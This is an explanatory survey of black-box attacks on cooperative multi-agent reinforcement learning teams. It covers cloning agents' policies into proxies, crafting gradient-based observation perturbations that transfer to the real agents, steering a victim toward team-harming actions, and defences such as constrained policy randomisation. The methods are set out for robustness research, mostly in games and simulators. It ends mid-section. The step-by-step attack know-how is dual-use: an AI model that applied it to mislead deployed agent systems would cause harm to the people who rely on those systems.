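# Black-box attacks on multi-agent systems through imitated copies of their agents

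## How a copied agent can be used against the original

A black-box attack on a multi-agent system is an attempt to make a team of trained agents fail without access to the neural networks that control them. One way to do this is to copy the agents. The attacker records what the agents observe and do, then trains new networks to imitate them. The attacker can inspect every number in these copies and work out which small change to an observation would make a copy take a harmful action. The attacker then makes the same change to the real agent's observation. If the copy resembles the original in the right way, the real agent takes a harmful action too.

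An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. The attacker's copy of a policy is a *proxy*, or surrogate. The *victim* is the team member whose observation the attacker alters at a given step, and the *target action* is the harmful action the attacker wants it to take. The alteration is called a *perturbation*. A perturbation computed on the proxy *transfers* if it also changes the real agent's action. Unlike a white-box attacker, a black-box attacker cannot read the policies' parameters. Researchers build these attacks to test robustness, and they run nearly all of the tests in games and other simulations.

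### Agents that train together and act apart

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes the standard model of cooperation among several agents, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each step the world is in some state s. Agent i receives only an observation o_i, which usually covers just part of s, and picks an action a_i. All agents act at the same time, and their actions form the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n). The world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a, and the whole team receives a single reward R(s, a), which makes the problem cooperative.

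One misled agent can do serious harm to the whole team because the best action for one agent often depends on what the others are doing. By the time the mistake shows, the others have already committed to actions based on their own observations.

Under Amato's definition, a policy generally depends on the agent's whole history of observations and actions, because a single partial view may leave out something the agent saw earlier. Policies that use only the current observation can be arbitrarily worse. A copy without memory may therefore fail to reproduce an agent that has memory, so the attacker needs unbroken sequences of the agent's observations and actions.

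Most such teams train together and act separately. During training, in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use everything, including the true state and the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent has only its own observations. Most of the teams that researchers attack are trained with one of two algorithms of this type, QMIX or MAPPO. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) gives each agent its own estimate of how valuable its actions are and combines the estimates so that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. The agents' separate best choices therefore form the best joint choice. MAPPO, tested at length in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021), applies proximal policy optimisation, a standard method of improving a policy in limited steps, and adds a value function that uses global information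 during training and is not used afterwards.

Yu and colleagues also let agents of the same kind share one set of parameters. This common practice presumably helps an attacker, who has to imitate only one network instead of ten and can use recordings of every agent to do it.

### The test environments

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), by Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), uses small battles from the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit of one army, and the game's scripted AI controls the other army. A unit observes what is within a fixed radius: the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each ally and enemy, the latest actions of visible allies, and some terrain. An ally beyond that radius looks the same as a dead one. The unit can move, attack a particular enemy within shooting range, stop, or do nothing if it is dead, for a total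 of 7 to 70 possible actions depending on the battle. The usual score is the win rate. Maps are named after their armies, so 1c3s5z has one colossus, three stalkers and five zealots on each side, and 27m_vs_30m has 27 marines against 30. Much of the skill is in *focus fire*, where several units attack one enemy until it dies.

Some SMAC maps don't require observations, a weakness that matters for attacks on observations. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity. On several maps, among them 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane (20 zerglings and 4 banelings a side), these MAPPO policies did as well as policies with the full observations. Such a policy plays back a memorised sequence of moves and receives no observations that an attacker could alter. An attack on observations that makes an ordinary team fail on one of these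 maps therefore exploits a dependence that training happened to produce but the task did not require. SMACv2 randomises the armies and starting positions to make observations necessary.

Google Research Football, by Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019), is a three-dimensional football simulator with rule-based opponents. It offers full matches and short "Academy" scenarios, such as a counterattack or three attackers against one defender and a keeper. Its compact observation is a list of 115 numbers that covers the players' coordinates, the ball, and the state of the game. In the football tasks that Yu and colleagues used, every agent observes the full state, so nothing is hidden from any of them. A monitor could in principle compare two players' inputs and notice that they disagree.

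*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes three simpler families of tasks. In the particle environments, agents move about a plane and observe the relative positions of landmarks and of one another. One of these tasks, speaker-listener, also requires them to communicate. In Level-Based Foraging, agents on a grid collect food. Each agent and each item has a level, and a group can pick up an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. Some versions require all the agents to act on the food at once. In the robot warehouse, agents fetch requested shelves, deliver them to workstations and return them. Each robot sees a 3×3 patch of floor around itself and receives no reward until a delivery is complete. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*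 (2025) has since added harder versions of the foraging and warehouse tasks.

### Small changes with large effects

Why should a small change to an observation matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer for image classifiers that needs only a linear score. Let the score of an input x be w·x, and let an attacker add a change η in which no entry exceeds ε in size. The score becomes

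$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta .$$

If each input entry can change by at most ε, the change that raises a linear model's output most is η = ε sign(w), which moves every entry by the full ε in the direction that raises the output. With n entries and an average absolute weight of m, the output rises by εmn, so the gain grows with the number of entries even though none moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Random noise of the same size does much less because its changes mostly cancel out.

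There are two common ways to measure a perturbation δ:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm on the left is the largest change to any one entry. The Euclidean norm on the right is ordinary distance, which combines the changes to all entries. The two can differ greatly. A change of 0.1 to each of 105 entries has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.02, while a change of 1 to a single entry has a norm of 1 by either measure. A budget of ε in the L-infinity norm allows every feature to change by at most ε.

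The effect of a given perturbation budget depends on how the features are scaled. SMAC divides each feature by its maximum value, so a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker misstate a unit's health by a tenth of full health. For a categorical feature, such as a unit's type, a shift of 0.1 may produce a value that no unaltered observation would contain. The size of a perturbation is therefore only an indirect guide to its *detectability*, which is how reliably a monitor can tell attacked from normal operation.

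Neural networks are not linear, but over short distances they often behave as if they were, and an attacker can take several short steps instead of a long one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test of robustness. Starting from the true observation o, each step computes

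$$o^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(o^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{o} L(o^{k})\right).$$

Here L is a quantity the attacker wants to increase. To steer the agent away from its preferred action a*, the attacker can use L = −log π(a* | o), which rises as the policy π gives a* less probability. To steer it toward a target action ã, the attacker can use L = log π(ã | o). The gradient ∇L measures how L responds to each entry of the observation, the sign function keeps only the direction of that response, and α is the length of the step. The projection Π then limits each entry to within ε of its true value. Strictly, this is gradient *ascent*, despite the method's name. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, take ten steps of length ε/10, just enough to change an entry by ε in total, and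 also keep the result inside the valid range of observations. With a single step of length ε, the method reduces to the "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues.

Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. Their evidence covers single decisions by image classifiers. An attacker who faces a team of agents over hundreds of steps must also choose which agents to mislead, when to do it, and what to make them do.

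All of this requires the gradient, which an attacker needs the parameters to compute. A white-box attacker has the parameters. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares white-box attacks that run gradient ascent on the victims' own policies or use their critics, the networks that estimate future reward and safety cost. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, so it has to get a gradient from another source.

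### Training the copy

The simplest source is behavioural cloning. It is a form of imitation learning, which means training a policy to reproduce recorded behaviour without access to the reward behind it. Behavioural cloning treats each recorded observation as a question and the recorded action as its correct answer, and adjusts the parameters ψ of the copy to minimise

$$-\sum_{t} \log \hat\pi_\psi(a_t \mid o_t),$$

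which is small when the copy gives high probability to the actions the real agent took. For an agent with memory, o_t gives way to the history up to time t.

An attacker who records only an agent's actions can tell which option the agent ranked first, but not how close the second came. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train their copy of a single agent on its Q-values, the scores it assigns to every available action. These show how close the decision was, but the attacker must be able to query the agent to get them. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) instead trains its surrogate on prerecorded demonstrations of safe behaviour, which requires no queries.

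A cloned policy is reliable only near its training data. The recordings cover the situations that a competent team gets into, and training does not determine what the copy does elsewhere. A clone that acts on its own tends to drift, because a slightly wrong action leads to a situation slightly outside the data, where the clone is less accurate and makes a larger error. An attacker's proxy does not control the team, so this loop need not arise in the same form, but there are two related problems. First, the gradient search moves the observation away from what the agent really saw, which may well take it away from the data, and the search depends on the proxy being accurate for those altered observations. Second, each success pushes the real team into situations that are rare in normal play, such as a unit wandering off in the middle of a battle, so the proxy may become less accurate as the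 attack proceeds.

### When a change made for the copy works on the original

In a made-up example, the real agent observes two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and takes action A when x₁ − x₂ is positive and action B otherwise. It now observes (0.3, 0.1), which gives A a margin of 0.2. The attacker cannot see this rule, wants the agent to take action B, and may change each number by at most ε = 0.24.

Suppose the attacker has trained a proxy F that chooses A when 0.8x₁ − 1.2x₂ is positive. F also predicts A here, with a score of 0.12. To lower that score as fast as possible, the attacker reduces x₁ and raises x₂, each by 0.24, which gives (0.06, 0.34). Another proxy, G, chooses A when x₁ + 0.5x₂ is positive. It predicts A as well, with a score of 0.35. But both of G's weights are positive, so the attacker who holds G reduces both numbers and arrives at (0.06, −0.14). (A negative value is possible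 if the features are, for example, relative positions.)

| Observation | Real agent: x₁ − x₂ | F: 0.8x₁ − 1.2x₂ | G: x₁ + 0.5x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: (0.3, 0.1) | 0.20, action A | 0.12, action A | 0.35, action A |
| Altered with F: (0.06, 0.34) | −0.28, action B | −0.36, action B | 0.23, action A |
| Altered with G: (0.06, −0.14) | 0.20, action A | 0.216, action A | −0.01, action B |

The change computed on F also fools the real agent, while the change computed on G barely fools G and leaves the real agent's margin unchanged. A bigger budget would not help as long as the attacker lowers both numbers by the same amount, because the margin is the difference between them.

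More data would not necessarily expose G as a poor copy. Suppose that in normal operation x₂ is always a third of x₁, as it is in (0.3, 0.1). Then the real agent's margin is two thirds of x₁, F's score is 0.4 times x₁ and G's is seven sixths of x₁. All three have the same sign, whatever x₁ is. F and G therefore match the real agent's action on every recording the attacker could make, and the attacker cannot use held-out recordings to choose between them. The recordings show only how the agent responds along the line x₂ = x₁/3, and the attack moves observations off that line. A copy can match all of the original's recorded actions without matching its gradients, which the attacker needs.

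Even with F, an attack that works on the proxy can fail on the real agent. A budget of 0.07 is enough to change F's action, since it allows the observation (0.23, 0.17), where F's score is −0.02. The real agent's margin there is still 0.06, so it still takes action A. The change to the observation has to exceed 0.1 before the real agent switches actions. An attacker who tries to stay unnoticed by using the smallest change that works on the proxy may therefore choose one that is too small to work on the real agent.

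A standard measure of the difference between F and G is the cosine of the angle between each proxy's gradient and the real agent's, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is about 0.98 for F and 0.32 for G. In experiments with classifiers of handwritten digits, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that the higher this cosine, the more the perturbation computed on a surrogate resembled the one computed on the target. The cosine is only a relative guide, according to the study, because transfer also depends on how strongly the target responds to its inputs. Computing the cosine requires the real agent's gradient. Researchers who have it can check alignment after the fact, but a black-box attacker doesn't and has to try the perturbation to see whether it works.

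Perturbations computed on one network can also work against another, but they are usually less effective. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two digit classifiers of the same general type, one ordinary and one trained on perturbed images to resist them. The ordinary network had an error rate of 89.4% on perturbations computed on itself and 40.9% on those computed on the resistant network. The effect also depends on which network the attacker uses to compute the perturbations. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for single agents that act with the help of a learned model of their surroundings, tested perturbations computed on one agent against others in one simple reaching task. On a scale of lost performance from 0 to 1, perturbations from the best source averaged about 0.76 against other agents, and those from another source about 0.55. Neither experiment involved teams or imitated copies, so the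 results don't show how well a copy of a StarCraft unit would work for an attacker, but they give reason to expect that it would depend on the copy.

### What an attacker may know and change

"Black-box" rules out one kind of knowledge and leaves the rest open. Xiao and colleagues sort attacks on reinforcement learning by what the attacker knows and, separately, by what the attacker can alter: observations, actions, or the workings of the environment itself, such as the surface of a road. For teams, Andam and colleagues rank kinds of knowledge by how plausible it is that an outsider would have them. Policy weights are the least plausible, then pairs of observations and actions, then observations alone. Imitation needs the pairs. (An attacker with access to the training environment could instead train a surrogate from scratch, with no recordings, but that is a large thing to have.)

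AdapAM, the attack Chen, Wang and colleagues present in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), is black-box in that the attacker never reads the team's parameters, but the attacker can control the victim's actions while preparing the attack. In Andam and colleagues' Misalign attack, the attacker uses only observations. In their Hadamard attack, the attacker reads nothing from the team but still knows how many agents there are and the size and range of their observations.

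Attacks also differ in what the attacker can alter. Some change an agent's observations, which leaves its policy intact and works only if the policy responds badly. Others control the agent's actions directly and need no such perturbation. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both kinds as baselines, including the Wolfpack attack, which alters the actions of one agent and then those of further agents chosen to spread the disruption. Drops in win rate under different kinds of access are not directly comparable.

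| Access | What the attacker has | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows parameters | The weights of the policies | Exact gradients, without a copy | *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* |
| Knows observation-action pairs | Recordings of what agents saw and did | A proxy, whose perturbations may or may not transfer | AdapAM (Chen and colleagues) |
| Knows observations only | Recordings of what agents saw | No imitation, but a model of how the agents' observations relate | Misalign (Andam and colleagues) |
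| Knows nothing specific to the team's behaviour | The number of agents; the size and range of observations | Random noise or fixed patterns | Hadamard (Andam and colleagues) |
| Changes observations | The input of one or more agents | Intact policies acting on false information | AdapAM, Misalign, Hadamard |
| Changes one agent's actions | The output of one team member | A saboteur inside the team | AMI, as Chen and colleagues describe it |
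| Changes messages | What one agent passes to another | False information for teammates whose own sensors work | Possible only where agents communicate, as in speaker-listener |

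## The first imitation attacks, on single agents

Attacks through a stand-in network began with single agents in 2017, using stand-ins that were trained separately rather than copied from the target. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents on four Atari video games with three learning algorithms. Perturbations computed on the agents' own networks often cut the score by half or more, even when they changed each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little to show up in an ordinary 8-bit image. In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a separate agent on the same game and computed perturbations on that agent's network. These perturbations still lowered scores considerably in most games, but they did less damage than perturbations computed on the real agent, and less still when the attacker's agent had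 learned with a different algorithm.

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) describes an attack on a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. While the agent is still learning to play Pong, the attacker trains a replica on the same frames, actions and rewards. The replica learns from the rewards, as the agent does, and is not trained to reproduce the agent's actions. The attacker also alters frames during the agent's training so that the agent learns to lose. In a separate test, Behzadan and Munir computed perturbations on the agent under attack, and more than 70% of them also worked on a second network trained on the same experience. An attacker needs transfer in the opposite direction, from the replica to the agent.

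### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation entered with Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*. They borrowed a method that Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had designed for a harmless purpose, to give a game-playing agent a head start from recordings of human players. The method, DQfD for short, first trains a Q-network on recordings alone and then lets it play and go on learning. It minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

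$$J = J_1 + \lambda_{10} J_{10} + \lambda_E J_E + \lambda_W J_W.$$

The λs set how much each term counts. J_1 is the ordinary Q-learning loss, the squared gap between the value of an action and the reward it brought plus the discounted value of the next state. (It is "double" Q-learning because one network picks the best next action and another estimates its value, which reduces a tendency to overestimate.) J_10 does the same over ten recorded steps, so that late consequences reach earlier decisions sooner. J_W penalises large weights in the network, to keep it from overfitting a small set of recordings. The imitation is in J_E:

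$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\,[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)] - Q(s,a_E).$$

Here a_E is the recorded action, and the margin l is zero for that action and positive for every other. Behzadan and Hsu set the positive value to 0.8. Suppose the recorded action is "left", and the network's value is 5.0 for left and 4.5 for right. The loss is (4.5 + 0.8) − 5.0 = 0.3, and it reaches zero only when the value of left exceeds the value of right by at least 0.8.

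According to Hester and colleagues, pre-training has no effect without the margin loss. The recordings cover few situations and usually show only one action in each, so they contain no data on the value of the other actions. Q-learning alone would take the highest of the network's arbitrary estimates for those actions and spread it through the network. The margin loss pushes these estimates below the value of the recorded action, but by an amount that has little to do with how bad the actions are. An attacker's copy trained this way therefore learns which actions the agent prefers, but it can learn which of the others would do the most harm only through further play in the environment.

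Behzadan and Hsu assume that the attacker has a replica of the agent's environment and can see its rewards clearly, which makes that further play possible. Their copies therefore learn through both imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning.

### When to perturb, and whether it works

The test environment was CartPole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the velocity of the pole's tip. It earns 1 point per step until the pole tilts too far, the cart strays too far, or 500 steps have passed. Behzadan and Hsu copied three agents, trained with DQN, PPO2 (a version of PPO) and A2C, which learns a policy and a value estimate side by side. For each agent, they trained copies from 5,000, 2,500 and 1,000 recorded steps, which is only ten, five and two episodes if the agent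 always balances the pole to the end.

They then ran two experiments, one of which tested the timing of perturbations. The attacker had its own learning agent, which decided at every step whether to perturb. This agent lost 1 point for each perturbation, and at the end of the episode it received the difference between the maximum score and the real agent's score. Whenever it chose to perturb, the real agent took the action the copy rated lowest. Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every perturbation succeeds, so the experiment did not test whether perturbations computed on the copy would work on the real agent. They report the result as regret, the score the real agent lost to the attack.

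The other experiment tested whether attacks transferred from the copy to the real agent. At each step, the researchers computed a perturbation on the copy using the fast gradient sign method with a step of 0.01. If the perturbation changed the copy's action, they presented it to the real agent and counted a success if that agent's action changed too.

| Agent copied | Recorded steps | Timing: average regret | Timing: average perturbations | Transfer: successes per 500-step episode |
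|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 490.73 | 7.12 | 175.11 |
| DQN | 2,500 | 488.12 | 8.09 | 78.19 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 486.37 | 10.55 | 3.30 |
| A2C | 5,000 | 490.88 | 8.48 | 156.44 |
| A2C | 2,500 | 487.64 | 8.73 | 151.47 |
| A2C | 1,000 | 487.21 | 6.23 | 21.58 |
| PPO2 | 5,000 | 490.23 | 8.73 | 173.94 |
| PPO2 | 2,500 | 487.23 | 7.76 | 112.96 |
| PPO2 | 1,000 | 477.61 | 7.31 | 74.71 |

The timing figures are almost no evidence about copying. With only two actions, the worse one is nearly always the one the agent did not choose, so an attacker who knows what the agent is about to do hardly needs a copy to find it. A companion paper, *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019), confirms this. Its attacker used value estimates from the real agents and got practically the same results as with the copies, with regret between 488 and 491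 and about 7 to 9 perturbations.

The attack is less sparse than seven perturbations in a 500-step game would suggest, because it ends the game early. If the undisturbed agent scores the full 500, a regret of 490.73 means that the pole fell after about nine steps, so the attacker acted on roughly three in four of them. This share of steps is the *perturbation rate*, which is more informative than the raw count when an attack cuts episodes short.

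The transfer experiment is better evidence about copying because the copy has to supply a perturbation that works on the real agent's network. For the DQN, successes fall from 175.11 per episode when the copy is made from 5,000 recorded steps to 3.30 when it is made from 1,000. In the timing experiment, the 1,000-step copy had achieved a regret of 486, but that experiment assumed the copy could change the real agent's action about ten times in some fourteen steps. At the perturbation size tested in the transfer experiment, it did so about three times in five hundred steps.

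Behzadan and Hsu suggest that the trend arises because more demonstrations bring the copy's training data closer to the original's. That is plausible, but the number of demonstrations needed varies widely. The A2C copy does almost as well with 2,500 recorded steps as with 5,000 but collapses with fewer, while attacks from the PPO2 copy still transfer 75 times per episode with only 1,000.

The counts also leave out the number of attempts. A low count could mean that perturbations computed on the copy fail on the real agent, or that the copy seldom changes its own action within the budget, leaving no perturbation to try on the real agent. A handful of wrong pushes topples the pole, so episodes of 500 steps with 175 changed actions suggest that the experimenters recorded the changed actions without letting the agent carry them out. The experiment would then measure how often a perturbation transfers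 in ordinary play, but not how much harm a sustained attack does or whether the copy remains useful once the pole has begun to fall.

### Copying scores as well as choices

Xiao and colleagues, whose copy learns from the real agent's Q-values, took their loss from policy distillation, a technique for training one network to reproduce another's outputs. Write q for the real agent's vector of Q-values on a recorded observation and q̂ for the copy's. The softmax function turns each vector into probabilities, p = softmax(q/τ) and p̂ = softmax(q̂), and training minimises

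$$\sum_{i}\sum_{a} p_i(a)\,\ln\frac{p_i(a)}{\hat p_i(a)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree on every observation i. The temperature τ controls how much of the agent's hesitation the copy must reproduce. Say the real agent scores three actions 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0. A recording of its behaviour shows only that it took the first. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03, so the copy must learn that the decision was nearly a tie. At τ = 0.1 they sharpen to 0.73, 0.27 and practically zero.

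Near-ties are where a small perturbation can change the outcome, so the extra information is valuable. However, a copy can still produce the right scores for the wrong reason. In the earlier two-number example, where the real agent's margin was x₁ − x₂ and every recording had x₂ = x₁/3, scores would have exposed both faulty proxies. But a copy with the margin 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ would match the real agent's score exactly on every recording, even though its gradient is perpendicular to the real one. The attacker can rule out this copy only by querying the agent on observations it would not normally encounter, so even a good recording is not enough.

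Xiao and colleagues compared their imitated copies with other black-box attacks in TORCS, a driving simulator where the agent sees 84×84 images and chooses among nine combinations of steering and speed. Perturbations computed on a copy did more damage than those computed on a surrogate trained in the simulator, whether or not the copy had the same network structure as the original. The copy's resemblance to the original agent seems to have helped, since the surrogate had learned to drive but not to imitate that agent.

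Their finite-difference attack also beat the surrogates, and it uses no copy. It estimates the gradient by nudging each pixel up and down in turn and measuring how the agent's outputs change, which takes 14,112 queries for one image. A version that concentrates on regions with large gradients needs between about 1,200 and 6,100, still too many to make for every frame as the agent drives. An attacker who can query the agent for its scores doesn't strictly need a copy, but with one they can make the queries before the attack and then compute each perturbation quickly.

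In a 2022 version of the paper, Pan, Xiao and colleagues omit the imitation attack but give figures for the others. Over the first 500 frames in the driving simulator TORCS, with a budget of 0.05, perturbations from a surrogate cut the agent's reward from 571.4 to 45.2, finite differences cut it to 11.9, and a white-box attack cut it to 5.8. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the surrogate was more effective at the smaller budget of 0.005, cutting the reward from 8,257 to 2,150, while finite differences cut it only to 6,174. The TORCS result therefore does not support a general ranking of black-box methods.

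### Copying by eavesdropping

In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) removed the attacker's ability to interact with the environment or query the agent. The attacker can still intercept and alter what the agent sees, and may overhear its actions, its rewards, both or neither. These signals determine what the proxy learns. If the attacker overhears actions, the proxy is an "imitator", trained by behavioural cloning. If it overhears only rewards, the proxy is an "assessor", which predicts the total reward still to come. If it overhears neither, the proxy is a "psychic", which predicts the next frame from the current one.

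Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. For comparison, they trained a surrogate in each game with the same design as the real agent. Attacks built on the imitators worked about as well as those built on the surrogate in all four games, although the imitators had a different network structure and had never played. Assessors generally needed larger perturbations for the same effect. Psychics did worst, except in Breakout, where they roughly matched the imitators. The researchers attributed this to Breakout's predictability. Everything that moves in the game follows predictably from the current frame and the agent's behaviour, so predicting the next frame amounts to predicting what the agent will do.

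The most useful result for later work on teams was that the attacker can do without the environment, since an outsider is even less likely to have a working replica of a team's environment. The attack did need a lot of data. Inkawhich and colleagues filled a buffer with 100,000 recorded frames, trained on it for 30 passes in batches of 64, refilled it, and continued to 2.5 million iterations. If an iteration is one batch, they went through more than fifty buffers, or over five million frames. This doesn't contradict the 5,000 steps that were enough for CartPole, because images are much harder to learn from than CartPole's four numbers. But the CartPole figure is a poor guide to how much data other tasks need.

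An iterative attack with momentum, which refines the perturbation over several steps, did no better than a single-step attack. The researchers attribute this to the extra steps fitting the perturbation to peculiarities of the proxy that the real agent does not share. They also tried to choose when to attack without any access to the game. One network predicted the frame that would follow each possible action, the assessor assigned each frame a value, and the attacker struck only when the values differed widely, as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong. This worked much better than attacking at random moments, but not as well as timing attacks with a surrogate that had learned the game by playing it.

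### Copies against random noise

Before these tests, Inkawhich and colleagues noticed that small random noise was enough to disrupt ordinary Atari agents, which never see noisy frames in training. An attack on such an agent may succeed simply because it disturbs the image, so they first trained all the agents they attacked on noisy frames.

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, studied an attacker who can only watch the agent. They trained a network on 500 recorded episodes to predict the agent's next action from past observations and actions. For DQN agents, it was right 93% of the time in CartPole, 86% in Space Invaders and 97% in Pong. In CartPole, perturbations computed on this copy changed the agents' actions more often than random noise of the same size did, but lowered their scores by about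 as much. Many of the changed actions evidently had little effect on the score, so a higher rate of transfer does not necessarily mean a larger loss. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, had reported that adversarial examples were an order of magnitude more effective than random noise, so the advantage over noise must depend heavily on the agent, the game and the way of measuring.

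This sets a minimum standard for the attacks on teams. A fall in a team's win rate shows that the team is fragile, but it is evidence that the copy helped the attack only if random perturbations of the same size, applied at the same moments, do clearly less damage.

An attacker using noise cannot control how the agent's behavior changes. Zhao and colleagues used their copy to alter a single frame so that the agent would change its action several steps later. With large enough perturbations, this worked more than 70% of the time. But they doubted that a copy would help an attacker decide which action to aim for, since the recordings never show what happens when a competent agent does something it normally avoids. Their attacks also weakened as an episode went on, and they suspected that the agent had moved into situations the copy had not been trained on. Both problems are worse in a team,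 where the damage done by one member's action also depends on what the others do.

### Randomising actions to spoil the copy

An agent's owner could make it harder to copy by making recordings of its behaviour less informative. Behzadan and Hsu sketched such a defence, called constrained randomisation of policy. The agent sometimes takes a random action instead of its best one, choosing only among actions whose expected loss is tolerable.

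Their printed algorithm has the condition backwards. In the text, the loss must be *less than* a maximum Ω_max, but the algorithm admits an alternative action a′ when Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) ≥ Ω_max, that is, when the loss is *at least* the maximum. If three actions are valued at 10, 9.8 and 3, and Ω_max is 0.5, the rule in the text lets the agent choose between the first two. Under the printed rule, the agent would never pick the harmless second action and would sometimes pick the disastrous third. This is surely a slip, but an agent built from the algorithm as printed would perform badly.

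Piazza and Behzadan (2021), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, correctly restated the rule as requiring a loss below a limit ρ. The agent takes its best action with probability δ and otherwise picks at random among the admissible alternatives, if there are any. The expected loss per decision is at most (1 − δ)ρ, which is 0.003 for δ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.01, one of their settings for CartPole. This loss is measured in the agent's own value estimates, which may be wrong. They tested the defence in CartPole, Breakout and Space Invaders against copies trained with DQfD. Early in training, copies made from recordings of the randomised agent generally played worse than copies made from ordinary recordings.

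They did not test whether perturbations computed on those copies transferred less often. A copy's skill at the game is a poor measure of this, because a copy that plays badly may still have gradients that are useful to an attacker. A more basic reason for doubt is that the rule allows randomness only where some alternative is almost as good as the best action. Where a mistake would be costly, the agent always takes its best action, so the recordings contain no randomness at the moments an attacker most wants to exploit. The randomness may even help the attacker by showing which alternatives the agent rates almost as highly as its best action.

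The tolerance would be hard to set for a team because each agent would estimate the loss from its own deviation by assuming its teammates act normally. Several small deviations at the same step could together cause a far greater loss than the sum of their separate losses.

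## Misleading one member of a StarCraft team

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern that later attacks on teams follow. The attacker first learns which action by one team member, the victim, would hurt the team most, then alters the victim's observation so that the victim takes that action. The paper tested this on a QMIX team playing the SMAC map 2s3z, where each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. With one member misled, the team went from winning almost every battle to winning none.

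### A wrong action and a costly one

An untargeted attack is meant only to stop the victim from taking its preferred action, which is often not enough to hurt a team. Suppose a Stalker rates shooting one Zealot at 5.0, shooting another at 4.9 and retreating at 1.0. An untargeted attack lowers the first rating until another action overtakes it, most likely shooting the other Zealot. That mistake does the team almost no harm. Retreating would hurt the team far more, but the attack does not steer the Stalker towards it.

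Lin and colleagues found that an untargeted gradient attack on the victim did less harm than making the victim act at random. The team won 28.7% of its battles under the attack and 3.4% when the victim acted at random. (They call the 28.7% "team rewards" but compare it with a win rate, so it is almost certainly a win rate too.) Part of the gap may arise because a forced action always takes effect, while a perturbation may not change the victim's choice at all.

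Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap on the same map. They altered the agents' observations by up to 0.05 per feature to lower the score of each agent's best action. A QMIX team still won 9.38% of its battles and a MAPPO team 65.62%. The agents kept fighting, though in a disorganised way, and their second-choice actions were sometimes good enough. When the researchers instead took control of a single Stalker and trained it to make its team lose, neither team won a battle. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* draws the same distinction for safety costs, since an attack that changes an agent's action as much as possible can be very disruptive without targeting the cost.

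### Learning what would hurt the team

To find costly actions, Lin and colleagues trained an adversarial policy by reinforcement learning. During this training the attacker chooses the victim's actions and tries to maximise the negative of the team's reward,

$$-\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

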